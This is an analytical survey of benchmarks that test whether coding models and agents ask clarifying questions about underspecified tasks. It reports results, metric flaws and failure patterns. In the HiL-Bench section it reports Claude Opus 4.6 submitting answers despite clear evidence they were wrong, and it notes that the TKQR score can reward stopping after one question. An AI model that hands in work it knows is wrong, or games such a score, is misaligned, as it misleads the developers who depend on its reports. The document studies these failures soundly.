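Fang and colleagues built ClarifyCodeBench, the source of the A + B example, from the puzzles in LiveCodeBench. Two PhD students deleted one to three details from each problem without adding or rewriting anything. For each deletion, they wrote a key question that the deleted text answered. They then checked each other's edits to confirm that the remaining text sounded natural and no longer answered the question. Of the 419 resulting tasks, 199 lack one detail, 169 lack two and 51 lack three, for a total of 690 missing details.

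The test runs as a conversation:

1. The model reads the shortened problem and either asks exactly one question or returns finished code.
2. GPT-4o judges three times whether the question matches a key question, and the majority decides.
3. If the question matches, the simulated user replies with the deleted information. If not, it denies any ambiguity, as described earlier.
4. The conversation continues until the model returns code or reaches the limit of six rounds. Hidden tests for the original problem then check the code.

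The judge is fairly reliable. On a sample, it agreed with human labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The card stack

One problem describes a stack of 100 cards, each labelled 0. The program must process up to 100 instructions, which either put a new card on top or remove the top card and print its number. The original text adds that the stack always has at least one card. With the full text, the model started from a list of 100 zeros and solved the problem. With that sentence deleted, the model asked no questions and started from an empty list, so its program crashes if the first instruction is to remove a card.

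The deleted sentence was only a reminder. The remaining text still gives 100 starting cards and at most 100 instructions, so the stack can't be empty when the program has to remove a card. Fang and colleagues present this case as a failure to notice a missing condition, but the model overlooked a fact that was still in the text. A careful reader would have had no reason to ask whether the stack could be empty.

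Another of their examples has the same weakness. The annotators deleted a sample output showing that the answer for "ABC" is "ABCBA", and the model wrote a program that returns "ABCCBA". Both are palindromes, but the remaining text still asked for the shortest palindrome. These two examples show that some of the questions models failed to ask were unnecessary, though not how common this is among the 419 tasks.

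### Question quality and correct code

Fang and colleagues tested six models and ran one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without extended reasoning. The question score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds key questions early. The last two columns give pass@1.

| Model | Question score | Questions per task | Correct code, details deleted | Correct code, complete problems |
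|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.07 | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.12 | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.21 | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

The average task needed 1.65 questions. Only Gemini asked more than that, and many of its questions missed the key points. Claude wrote code immediately on most tasks.

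The models wrote correct code 8 to 20 percentage points less often when details were missing, even though they were free to ask for them. The last two columns may compare different problems, so some of this gap could reflect differences in difficulty. Every score for complete problems is a multiple of 1.25%, as it would be if the researchers had used 80 problems, and the benchmark includes 80 fully specified tasks. The missing details clearly mattered, though, because the models wrote more correct programs when the researchers gave them all the key questions and answers in advance.

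Reasoning didn't make Claude better at asking questions. Its question score stayed at 0.12, and it asked slightly fewer questions. Its code improved a little on complete problems and got worse on those with missing details. Fang and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model after it has committed to an interpretation. But Claude was the only model they tested with and without reasoning, and they capped its output at 8,192 tokens when reasoning was on, so it may have run out of tokens on some hard problems.

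Newer models still miss most of the gaps. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the same 419 tasks at low reasoning effort, and GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%.

### A score that can reward stopping early

The question score is called the turn-discounted key question rate, or TKQR. Let n be the number of questions the model asks and K the number of key questions for the task. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i matches a key question that the model hasn't already asked, and 0 otherwise. Then:

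TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to n] ÷ [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to min(n, K)]

A key question earns 1 point if asked in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The score is the model's total divided by the best total it could have reached. If a task has two key questions and the model asks them in turns 1 and 3, it earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points. The best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 1.5 / 1.63, or about 0.92.

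The weakness is in min(n, K), the smaller of the questions asked and the questions needed. If the model asks one correct question and then writes code, n is 1. The best possible total is then also 1, and the model gets a perfect score with half of the information still missing. Dividing by the best total for all K questions would avoid this:

| Questions asked on a task that needs two | TKQR as defined | Dividing by the total for all K |
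|---|---|---|
| Both key questions, in turns 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both key questions, in turns 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One key question, then code | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| One key question, one useless question, then code | 0.61 | 0.61 |

As defined, the score ranks a model that stops after one correct question above a model that finds both missing details but wastes a turn in between. This flaw can't affect the 199 tasks with a single missing detail. On the other 220, it probably makes the models look better than they were, assuming the researchers computed the score as defined.

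Fang and colleagues report a second score, which compares the number of rounds with the number needed. DeepSeek did best, at 0.50. The score doesn't depend on what the questions are about, so a model could do well by asking the right number of useless ones.

### When two or three details are missing

The share of tasks on which a model asks every key question is easier to interpret. With one missing detail, DeepSeek asked the key question in 30% of tasks and Gemini in 27%. With two missing, the best model, Gemini, asked both key questions in 8% of tasks. With three, the share was almost zero for every model.

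Fang and colleagues conclude that clarification gets much harder as gaps accumulate, but multiplying the chances of noticing each gap explains most of the decline. If Gemini has a 27% chance of noticing each missing detail independently, it should notice both of two details about 7% of the time and all of three about 2% of the time, or one task in 51. Its actual results are close to that, so a second gap doesn't seem to make the first harder to notice.

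That doesn't help the developer, since failing to ask a single question can be enough for the model to write the wrong program. To ask both key questions in half of the two-gap tasks, a model would have to notice each missing detail about 71% of the time. To ask all three in half of the three-gap tasks, it would need to notice each one about 79% of the time.

### Which details models notice

Fang and colleagues sorted the deleted details into ten types. The questions below are typical of each.

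| Type | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Terminology | What do the symbols in the grid stand for? |
| Behaviour | Should the function change the original object or return a new one? |
| Edge cases | What should the program return if there is no solution? |
| Indices and ranges | Does counting start at 0 or 1? |
| Ordering and atomicity | Do the updates happen one by one or all at once? |
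| Output format | Does each answer go on its own line? |
| Comparison rules | Which item comes first in a tie? |
| Units | Is the result in seconds or minutes? |
| Collection semantics | What makes an element of the collection active? |
| Numerical precision | How many decimal places should the program print? |

Without extended reasoning, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek each asked about every missing detail of numerical precision and two-thirds of the missing units. No model asked about more than 12.5% of missing comparison rules or 16.7% of missing collection details, and three of the five models never asked about ordering. Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to how local the gap is. A number without a unit looks incomplete, but a reader notices what is missing from "Sort the players by score" only by imagining two players with the same score.

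The explanation is plausible, but the percentages are probably based on very few cases. Three models scored exactly 66.7% on units, which could be two cases out of three, and 12.5% could be one out of eight. The figures for terminology and output format are more reliable because those types were the most common.

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides ambiguity differently, into six types based on why the user left something out, such as a habit of omitting context. These types are hard to apply consistently. When 20 people sorted 200 items into them, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.66. A detector that treats each type differently would face the same difficulty.

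### Other ways to make a problem unclear

ClarifyCodeBench follows HumanEvalComm, which Wu and Fard first released in 2024. They modified problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from 2021, to make the descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, then measured how often models asked questions and how good the questions were. Fang and colleagues point out that HumanEvalComm doesn't record the specific ambiguity in each problem, so it can't show in detail which kinds of ambiguity models overlook. ClarifyCoder, covered later, uses similarly altered problems as training data.

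Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made much larger changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 750 problems three times, once by removing the goal, once by removing constraints and once by replacing precise terms with vague ones. For example, a request to add up the even numbers in a list became a request to "process" the list. Three software engineers reviewed the rewrites, and the team discarded or corrected about 12%.

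When GPT-4o had to write code without asking questions, it solved 89% of a set of clear problems and 9% of the versions with details deleted. Among eleven models and agents that could ask questions, the best, listed in the paper as GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing details. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%, and two others recovered less than 40%.

These results are far better than those on ClarifyCodeBench, probably because the gaps are harder to miss. A request for a function that "processes" a list, for example, clearly leaves out what the function should do. The instructions also told the agents not to guess, and an agent could ask several questions in one message. The best model averaged about 1.5 turns per recovered detail. Li and colleagues conclude that detecting ambiguity in standard tasks is largely solved, but that seems true only of glaring gaps.

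ClarEval also has a score that discounts late questions, but it divides by the total number of missing details. An agent that obtains one of two missing details in the first turn and then stops gets 0.5, whereas TKQR would give it 1.

Li and colleagues describe vague terms as the hardest type for agents, but their figures on questions hardly support this, since GPT5-Coder recovered 94% to 96% of the missing details for all three types. The paper also prints identical figures for two different measures, so its comparisons between types need caution.

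In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang and colleagues reworded problems instead of shortening them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote four versions of each of 1,304 tasks, one for each type of ambiguity:

- Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings, such as "pattern" in the `filter_by_substring` example.
- Syntactic ambiguity comes from grammar. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the last word could mean the sorted list or the original one.
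- Semantic ambiguity comes from a phrase or sentence, such as "remove duplicate occurrences".
- Vagueness comes from omitted detail, as in "the product of the digits".

The average length changed by less than 3%, so the texts give little sign that anything is wrong. People checked all 1,312 versions of the first 328 tasks but not the other 3,904 versions. The checking took more than 246 hours.

Pass@1 fell by 7.2 percentage points on average across six models released between 2023 and January 2025. About half of the decline came from GPT-4, which lost 27 to 32 points on the tasks from one source, whatever the type of ambiguity. Without GPT-4, the average loss was about 4 points. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) reports that GPT-4's pass@1 on another set of altered tasks fell from 38.6% to 15.6% with ambiguous descriptions, 10.4% with incomplete ones and 8.4% with contradictory ones. Ambiguity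 has no standard effect on pass@1, because the loss depends on how the researchers alter the text.

Yang and colleagues also asked models directly whether a description was ambiguous. They used equal numbers of clear originals and reworded versions, so a model that flagged everything would have a precision of 50%, and most models scored close to that. On one set of 164 tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged every description with semantic ambiguity, and its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 162 of the 164 originals. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, because the researchers had removed the originals' sample inputs and outputs, which often show which reading is intended.

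Many of the flags would also have been hard to turn into a useful question. On the same tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the descriptions with syntactic ambiguity, but it identified the ambiguous words or offered plausible readings in only 25%.

Models thus seem to call nearly every text ambiguous when asked to judge it, and to ask few questions when they can write code instead. Neither behaviour separates clear requests from unclear ones. The two findings come from different models and problems, so how the researchers framed the task may not be the only cause of the difference.

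Differences between programs were more informative. Yang and colleagues generated five programs for each description and counted how many pairs differed on at least one test. For GPT-4, the share rose from 14% on the clear HumanEval tasks to 28% on the ambiguous versions, and for DeepSeek-V3 from 7% to 17%. A detector could use this disagreement as a signal of ambiguity, but it would also flag some clear tasks.

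### Public problems with no project around them

Puzzles from programming sites usually spell out their rules, so deleting a detail leaves an otherwise precise text with one detail missing. But a developer's request may be a single sentence that leaves out dozens of details, some of which the developer hasn't thought about, so there is no deleted sentence to serve as the answer.

To check how realistic their requests were, Li and colleagues had two experts rate 50 of them for naturalness. The requests scored 4.12 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. However, a request can sound natural even if it omits details that developers rarely leave out.

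The original problems are also public, so models may have seen them in training. Fang and colleagues chose relatively recent problems to limit this, and they argue that any remaining leakage would make the models look better than they are. That holds for the code, because a model that has memorized the original problem can fill in the missing detail. But leakage could lower the scores for asking questions, because a model that has memorized the detail has no need to ask about it, and the benchmark counts not asking as a miss. In ClarEval, GPT-4o wrote correct code for almost 10% of the problems whose goal was missing. It may have guessed some of the goals from the remaining context, but it may also have memorized others.

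These tests also give the model no project to explore. Fang and colleagues deliberately left out agents to measure the models alone. A model that receives only a shortened problem must ask or guess, while a coding agent could look for a missing tie-breaking rule in a neighbouring function or an existing test. An agent may therefore need to ask fewer questions than these benchmarks require, but it also has to work out which missing details it can find in the project and which it can get only from the user.

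## Experiments that withhold information in repository tasks

Researchers remove information from tasks set in whole repositories and record whether agents find it, ask for it or guess. These experiments test whether agents can distinguish information they can look up from information only the user knows.

### How often real issues are underspecified

Several of these experiments build on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from issues reported to 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) reports that these developers rated 76% of the issues at least somewhat underspecified and 39% too vague to show what a successful solution would look like. These ratings cover public issues, which differ from requests typed to an agent because a developer using an agent may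 write less than someone filing an issue but is also available to answer questions.

OpenAI released the 500 tasks that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 it had abandoned that set too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tasks were still flawed and that models had memorised many of the problems. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but the pass rate of leading models on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later audit found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks. In some, the description omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.

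Three of the experiments below take tasks from these two benchmarks. Some tasks may therefore have had gaps before the researchers removed anything, and models may remember the missing details, as with the public puzzles. Two of the studies keep only tasks that models can solve with full information, which reduces the problem of existing gaps but not the problem of memorization.

### Asking about shortened issues

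Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al., ICLR 2026) used GPT-4o to condense each issue in SWE-bench Verified into a summary that conveys the general problem but omits the details needed to fix it. It then tested agents in three settings: with the full issue, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full issue, the developers' discussion of it and a list of the files to change.

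The summaries contain less detail than most naturally vague issues, which more often include code, error messages or steps for reproducing a bug, so the missing information should have been easy to notice.

When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, every model solved more issues than with the summary alone, so the models could evidently use the answers. Some used them much better than others. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

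A second test made asking optional and gave each model a mixture of full and shortened issues. A neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one told it to check carefully for missing information, and a strong one told it that success depended on having every relevant detail. Each table cell gives the false positive rate (asking about a full issue) followed by the false negative rate (not asking about a shortened one).

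| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

For most models, a stronger prompt reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that made fewer errors of both kinds with the strong prompt than with the neutral one. Its results date from 2025, and the model is no longer current. Qwen3 Coder never asked questions but sometimes did well anyway, as when it fixed a problem with two-digit years by recalling web standards.

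The test counted only questions asked in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify this limit by saying that models rarely recover if they don't engage early, but under it, an agent that read the code for ten turns and then asked an excellent question would count as a miss.

### How often an interruption would be justified

About half the issues in that test were underspecified, so 88% of Claude Sonnet 4's interruptions with the neutral prompt would have been justified. The share would be lower if fewer tasks were unclear. If 200 of 1,000 tasks were underspecified, the model would ask about 112 of them, given its 44% false negative rate, and about 64 of the 800 clear tasks, given its 8% false positive rate. About 64% of its 176 interruptions would then be justified. With only 50 underspecified tasks, the share would be 27%. With 200 underspecified tasks and the strong prompt's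 error rates, it would be 87%.

A developer would notice the 64 needless questions more readily than the 88 gaps the model missed. But if a question takes 3 minutes and rework takes 60, as in the earlier example, the needless questions take about three hours in total, while the missed gaps lead to 88 hours of rework if each causes a misreading. A detector with these error rates should probably ask more often, even though more than a third of its questions are already unnecessary.

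### Exploring first or asking at once

The models also differed in when they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask about behaviour they couldn't determine from it. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details they could have found in the project. DeepSeek also asked about implementation details that the simulated user didn't know.

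Claude Sonnet 4 asked an average of 4.0 questions per issue, and Qwen asked 6.0. To estimate how much new information the answers supplied, Vijayvargiya and colleagues represented the meaning of each model's text before and after the exchange as lists of numbers and measured the distance between them. The distance was 0.171 for Claude and 0.179 for Qwen, so by this measure Claude obtained nearly as much new information with a third fewer questions. The measure treats all information as equally useful. The comparison is also a little unfair to Qwen, whose prompt had an extra step requiring it to ask questions first.

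### Gaps that appear during the work

Readers can tell that an Ambig-SWE summary is vague without opening the project. The gaps in HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, are much harder to see in advance. Half of its 300 tasks are programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the other half come from BIRD, a collection in which the agent answers a question about a database by writing an SQL query. Annotators planted three to five blockers in each task.

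| Type of blocker | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 476 (42%) | A program must warn about an outdated feature, but nothing specifies the wording or the version number. |
| Ambiguous request | 408 (36%) | A question refers to the "early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period. |
| Contradictory information | 247 (22%) | One requirement is to preserve the attribution in referral links, and another is to sanitise the links. |

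The types overlap somewhat. One blocker that the paper lists as ambiguous includes a requirement to update the display when a default country changes and another to ignore most such changes.

Each blocker had to meet seven criteria. It had to be realistic, fit the task, have one definite answer, and make the result wrong if left unresolved. The answer couldn't appear anywhere in the project, be revealed by resolving another blocker, or be found by guessing or searching. The last rule excluded common defaults, such as three retries after a failed connection. Trinh and colleagues then ran two checks on each task. Models had to fail at least 95% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one model had to succeed about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

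The agent asks questions by calling a tool. Llama 3.3 70B compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets the answer to only one, and a very broad question gets none. Measured against human labels, the model's judgments had 97% precision and 91% recall.

The main results are below. Ask-F1 is the F1 score for the agent's questions, and the two success columns give pass@3.

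| Model | Tasks | Success with all answers supplied | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
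| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Every model's score fell by 51 to 81 percentage points when it had to ask for the answers, partly because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of noticing each of four blockers would notice all four in 14% of attempts, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, close to the 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4 on SQL, far below its actual 17.3%, so a model's chance of noticing a blocker must vary a lot from task to task.

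Ask-F1 also doesn't predict success very well. On programming tasks, Gemini had the best Ask-F1 in the table, but Claude solved more tasks. Useless questions lower precision, which counts for half of Ask-F1, but an agent can still pass a task however many of them it asks.

In the paper's longer list of results, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks with a recall of 55%, whereas GPT-5.4 had solved 1.3%. On SQL, GPT-5.5 solved 27%, fewer than Claude Opus 4.6. The large programming gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that the low scores on those tasks don't reflect a fixed limit, and newer models may have improved further. Trinh and colleagues also raised a smaller model's scores through training, which a later section covers.

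### What an agent can detect from the request alone

Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks with only the tool for asking questions. It could read the request but couldn't inspect the database, look up business rules or run a query. Its recall of blockers fell from 61% to 11%.

Recall fell less for contradictions than for missing or ambiguous information, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself. A request for "overcrowded" schools, by contrast, looks complete until the agent searches the database and finds neither a definition nor a column with that label. A detector that reads only the request would therefore miss most of the gaps in these tasks, and so would an agent that can ask questions only before it starts work.

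The 11% comes from one model on only the SQL tasks, and Trinh and colleagues designed the blockers to come to light during the work. It therefore isn't an estimate for ordinary requests, which may have more obvious gaps. But the result shows that recall can depend heavily on when an agent looks for gaps. The three-turn limit in Ambig-SWE would hide this effect.

### Three ways of failing to ask

Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and they describe a different pattern for each family of models.

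GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. When a request asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 searched for badges of any kind. In another task, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a column called `economic_resilience`, even though the business rules stated that this column didn't exist in the production database. Both models asked fewer than two questions per task, and their failures looked much the same whether or not they could ask.

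Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice a problem but less likely to act on it. It explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as other models, and sometimes wrote that a task was impossible before submitting an answer anyway. On SQL tasks, in 45% of the failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The figure was still 40% when Claude could ask for help. Each percentage is based on only 20 failures.

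On SQL tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced many broad questions (6.6 per task), and only 36% of them matched a blocker. The answers made it less likely to stall before making the crucial tool call, but it then tended to make the call with the wrong details.

A prompt to look for gaps might help the GPT models, while Claude may need a rule requiring it to ask once it concludes that it is stuck. But these patterns are clearest on SQL. On programming tasks the model families looked more alike, and when agents could ask, more of their failures came from leaving the work incomplete.

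### Which missing details matter

Every blocker in HiL-Bench matters by design, so the benchmark can't show whether agents ask about details that make no difference. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, sort missing details by their effect on the outcome:

1. A model marks the pieces of information in a request that it could remove, and estimates how much harm each removal would do and how easily an agent could guess the missing piece.
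2. A model writes a version of the request with one or two of the pieces deleted.
3. Agents attempt the new version several times. The missing detail is "outcome-critical" if no attempt succeeds, "divergent" if some succeed and the attempts end in different states, and "benign" if they all succeed.

Pu and colleagues discard versions that have become a different but complete task. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that returns everyone has done nothing wrong.

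The benchmark has 285 of these shortened tasks, 100 of them from SWE-Bench Pro. The first column below shows how often each model asked a question across those 100 tasks. The other columns show pass@3 for the 31 tasks with an outcome-critical detail missing.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Original request | Detail missing, can't ask | Detail missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 72% | 0% | 71% |
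| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 84% | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 80% | 39% | 35% |

GPT-5.2 recovered almost all the performance it had lost, but it asked questions indiscriminately. It asked in 81% of attempts overall. Even if it asked in every attempt at the other 65 tasks, it must also have asked in nearly half of its attempts at the 35 benign tasks, which it had completed every time without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and improved little.

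Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask in other kinds of work, in 73% of attempts on a benchmark about using online tools and 79% on one about office tasks. A model's tendency to ask in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Perhaps a repository offers so much to explore that the model settles on an answer without asking, or perhaps its training on coding tasks rewarded finishing without help.

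Whether a detail is critical also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical tasks without the withheld detail, while GPT-5.2 solved none. A harness that labels details in advance would need to update the labels when it switches models.

Vague wording can do more harm than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks, its pass@3 was 29.6% with details deleted and 19.2% with details replaced by phrases such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase leads the model to make a confident assumption, whereas a deletion may leave a noticeable gap.

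### Requests in their original wording

Researchers can control the gaps they create by deleting text, but those gaps may not resemble the ones people leave. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) kept the original wording of 163 issues from 31 Python and Java projects. GPT-5.4 compared each issue with the developers' eventual solution and listed the requirements the issue left implicit, an average of 4.5 per task. Two of the researchers then reviewed every list.

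In one task, an issue reports that a program strips spaces from the ends of values when it imports tab-separated files. The task implicitly requires the agent to leave imports of comma-separated files unchanged. An agent that fixed both formats would have misread the scope of the request, even though the issue looks complete.

Zhou and colleagues paired three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents had no user to ask. They solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best pair, OpenCode with Kimi K3, solved 49.7%. A judge model assigned each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong. Missed requirements accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pair, and were the largest category for most pairs. Planning mistakes accounted for 5.5% to 17.8%.

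Counting the earliest mistake favours this result because requirements come first. An agent that missed a requirement and also wrote faulty code counts only under requirements. The judge also sees only what the agent writes and does. OpenCode's records covered 43.8% of the places that needed changing, against 79.7% for Claude Code, yet OpenCode solved slightly more tasks on average, so its records probably left out some of what it had found. Since the reference lists draw on the finished solution, some items may reflect choices that nobody could have inferred from the issue. The study can't show how many of the missed requirements the agents would have recovered by asking a question.

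### When the agent asks but still builds the wrong thing

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) withholds far more information. Agents build a whole program from a short request in an empty workspace. The 480 tasks come from real open-source projects in 12 languages. A request averages 276 tokens, while the full requirements document behind it averages 6,764. The agent can ask 16 questions, and a simulated user replies only from prepared records, giving at most three points per reply.

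With the vaguest requests, Claude Opus 4.8 obtained 69.6% of the hidden requirements and passed 38.2% of the test cases, the highest pass rate. GPT-5.5 obtained more of the requirements (73.7%) but passed fewer tests (37.2%).

To test how well agents use answers, separately from how well they ask questions, Peng and colleagues took 50 of the smaller projects and added every recoverable answer to the request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full document, which has the same information in an organised form. Allowing more questions didn't reliably help. When GLM-5.1's limit rose from 16 questions to 24, it obtained more of the hidden requirements (71%, up from 64%) but passed fewer of the tests (34.4%, down from 37.4%).

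Ready-to-run examples helped much more. When the workspace contained files with sample inputs and expected outputs, GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of the tests. It could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it collected slightly fewer requirements with the files than without them. The files let it check its interpretation by running the code.

HiL-Bench seems to show the opposite, since its models solved between 67% and 91% of tasks once they had all the answers. But its agents have to apply only three to five answers to an existing project, whereas ICAE-Bench agents have to apply more than 20 while designing everything else. Noticing the missing information may be most of the problem in a small change, but in a large one an agent can ask the right question, get the right answer and still lose track of it.

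### Are simulated users too helpful?

All of these experiments except SWE-RPG use a program in place of the user, and that program may answer more questions, and with better information, than a real developer would. In Ambig-SWE, it has the list of files to change. In HiL-Bench, it has one exact answer to every blocker, although a developer may not have decided yet or may have to ask a colleague.

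Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people. They respond that it is meant to supply information in a controlled way, not to imitate a person, and that they limited it to three exchanges. Trinh and colleagues argue that fixed replies make the scores reproducible. King and Flanigan aim for more realism by giving their simulated user a range of personalities. Their simulated user never sees the solution or the tests, and it checks each reply for invented facts, such as a claim to have run some code.

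These measures address patience more than knowledge, but the objection doesn't affect every result equally. An agent decides whether to ask its first question before it sees any answer, so the false negative rates in Ambig-SWE would probably be similar with real users. The benefit of asking does depend on the answers, so Claude Sonnet 4's recovery to 89% of its full success rate is closer to a best case. The earlier calculation about replies that don't resolve the ambiguity applies here.

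In some ways these programs are less helpful than people. A colleague would probably answer a broad question by mentioning two or three things the agent needed to know, whereas the HiL-Bench tool would reply "irrelevant question". Agents might therefore resolve more blockers with a real colleague than in the benchmark.

An agent's expectations about the user also affect how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts at tool-use tasks, the model asked 266 questions in the first condition and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first condition and 16.7 in the second. The prompt changed only what the agent was told about the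 user, so the comparison measures the agent's restraint and not the effect of slow or careless answers.

The model used as the simulated user can also change the scores. Peng and colleagues tried three models in that role with the same instructions and records, and GLM-5.1's pass rate ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%. GLM-5.1 scored lowest with the model that revealed the most requirements. A difference of a few points between two agents therefore means little unless both questioned the same simulated user.

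## Tests of methods that compare candidate programs

An agent may miss a gap in a request but still reveal it when writing code, because programs written from the same unclear request often behave differently. When Yang and colleagues made short problems ambiguous, the share of GPT-4's program pairs that disagreed roughly doubled. Several detection methods run multiple programs written for the same request and use the differences in behavior to decide what to ask or how to rewrite the specification.

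### From disagreement to questions

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, introduced a method that later studies often use as a baseline. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a few test inputs for the requested function, including awkward ones. An ordinary program makes many more by altering these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the request.
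3. ClarifyGPT runs every program on every input. If all the outputs match, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs that behave alike and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what in the request allowed the difference and writes questions about it.
5. The model writes a final program from the request, the questions and the user's answers.

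The test inputs don't need correct answers, because ClarifyGPT only compares the candidate programs' outputs with each other. For the request "Write a function to sort a list of elements", it asked only whether to sort in ascending or descending order. GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request, asked five questions. One was about the programming language, although the request included the first line of a Python function.

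In a test on MBPP, a collection of 427 beginner-level Python problems, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered the questions, and with their answers GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. If the score hardly changed on the other 287 problems, it rose by about 30 points on the flagged ones.

The participants learned what each problem required by reading the tests later used to grade the code. The gain was nearly as large on a stricter set of more than 100 tests per problem, so their answers probably conveyed more than a few expected outputs. But a developer who already had such tests could have given them to the model directly.

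Mu and colleagues don't report how many of the 140 problems were really ambiguous, and some of the disagreement may have come from bugs. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of containing a bug that affects the outputs. Five programs for a clear request would then disagree about 41% of the time, and each time ClarifyGPT would ask a needless question.

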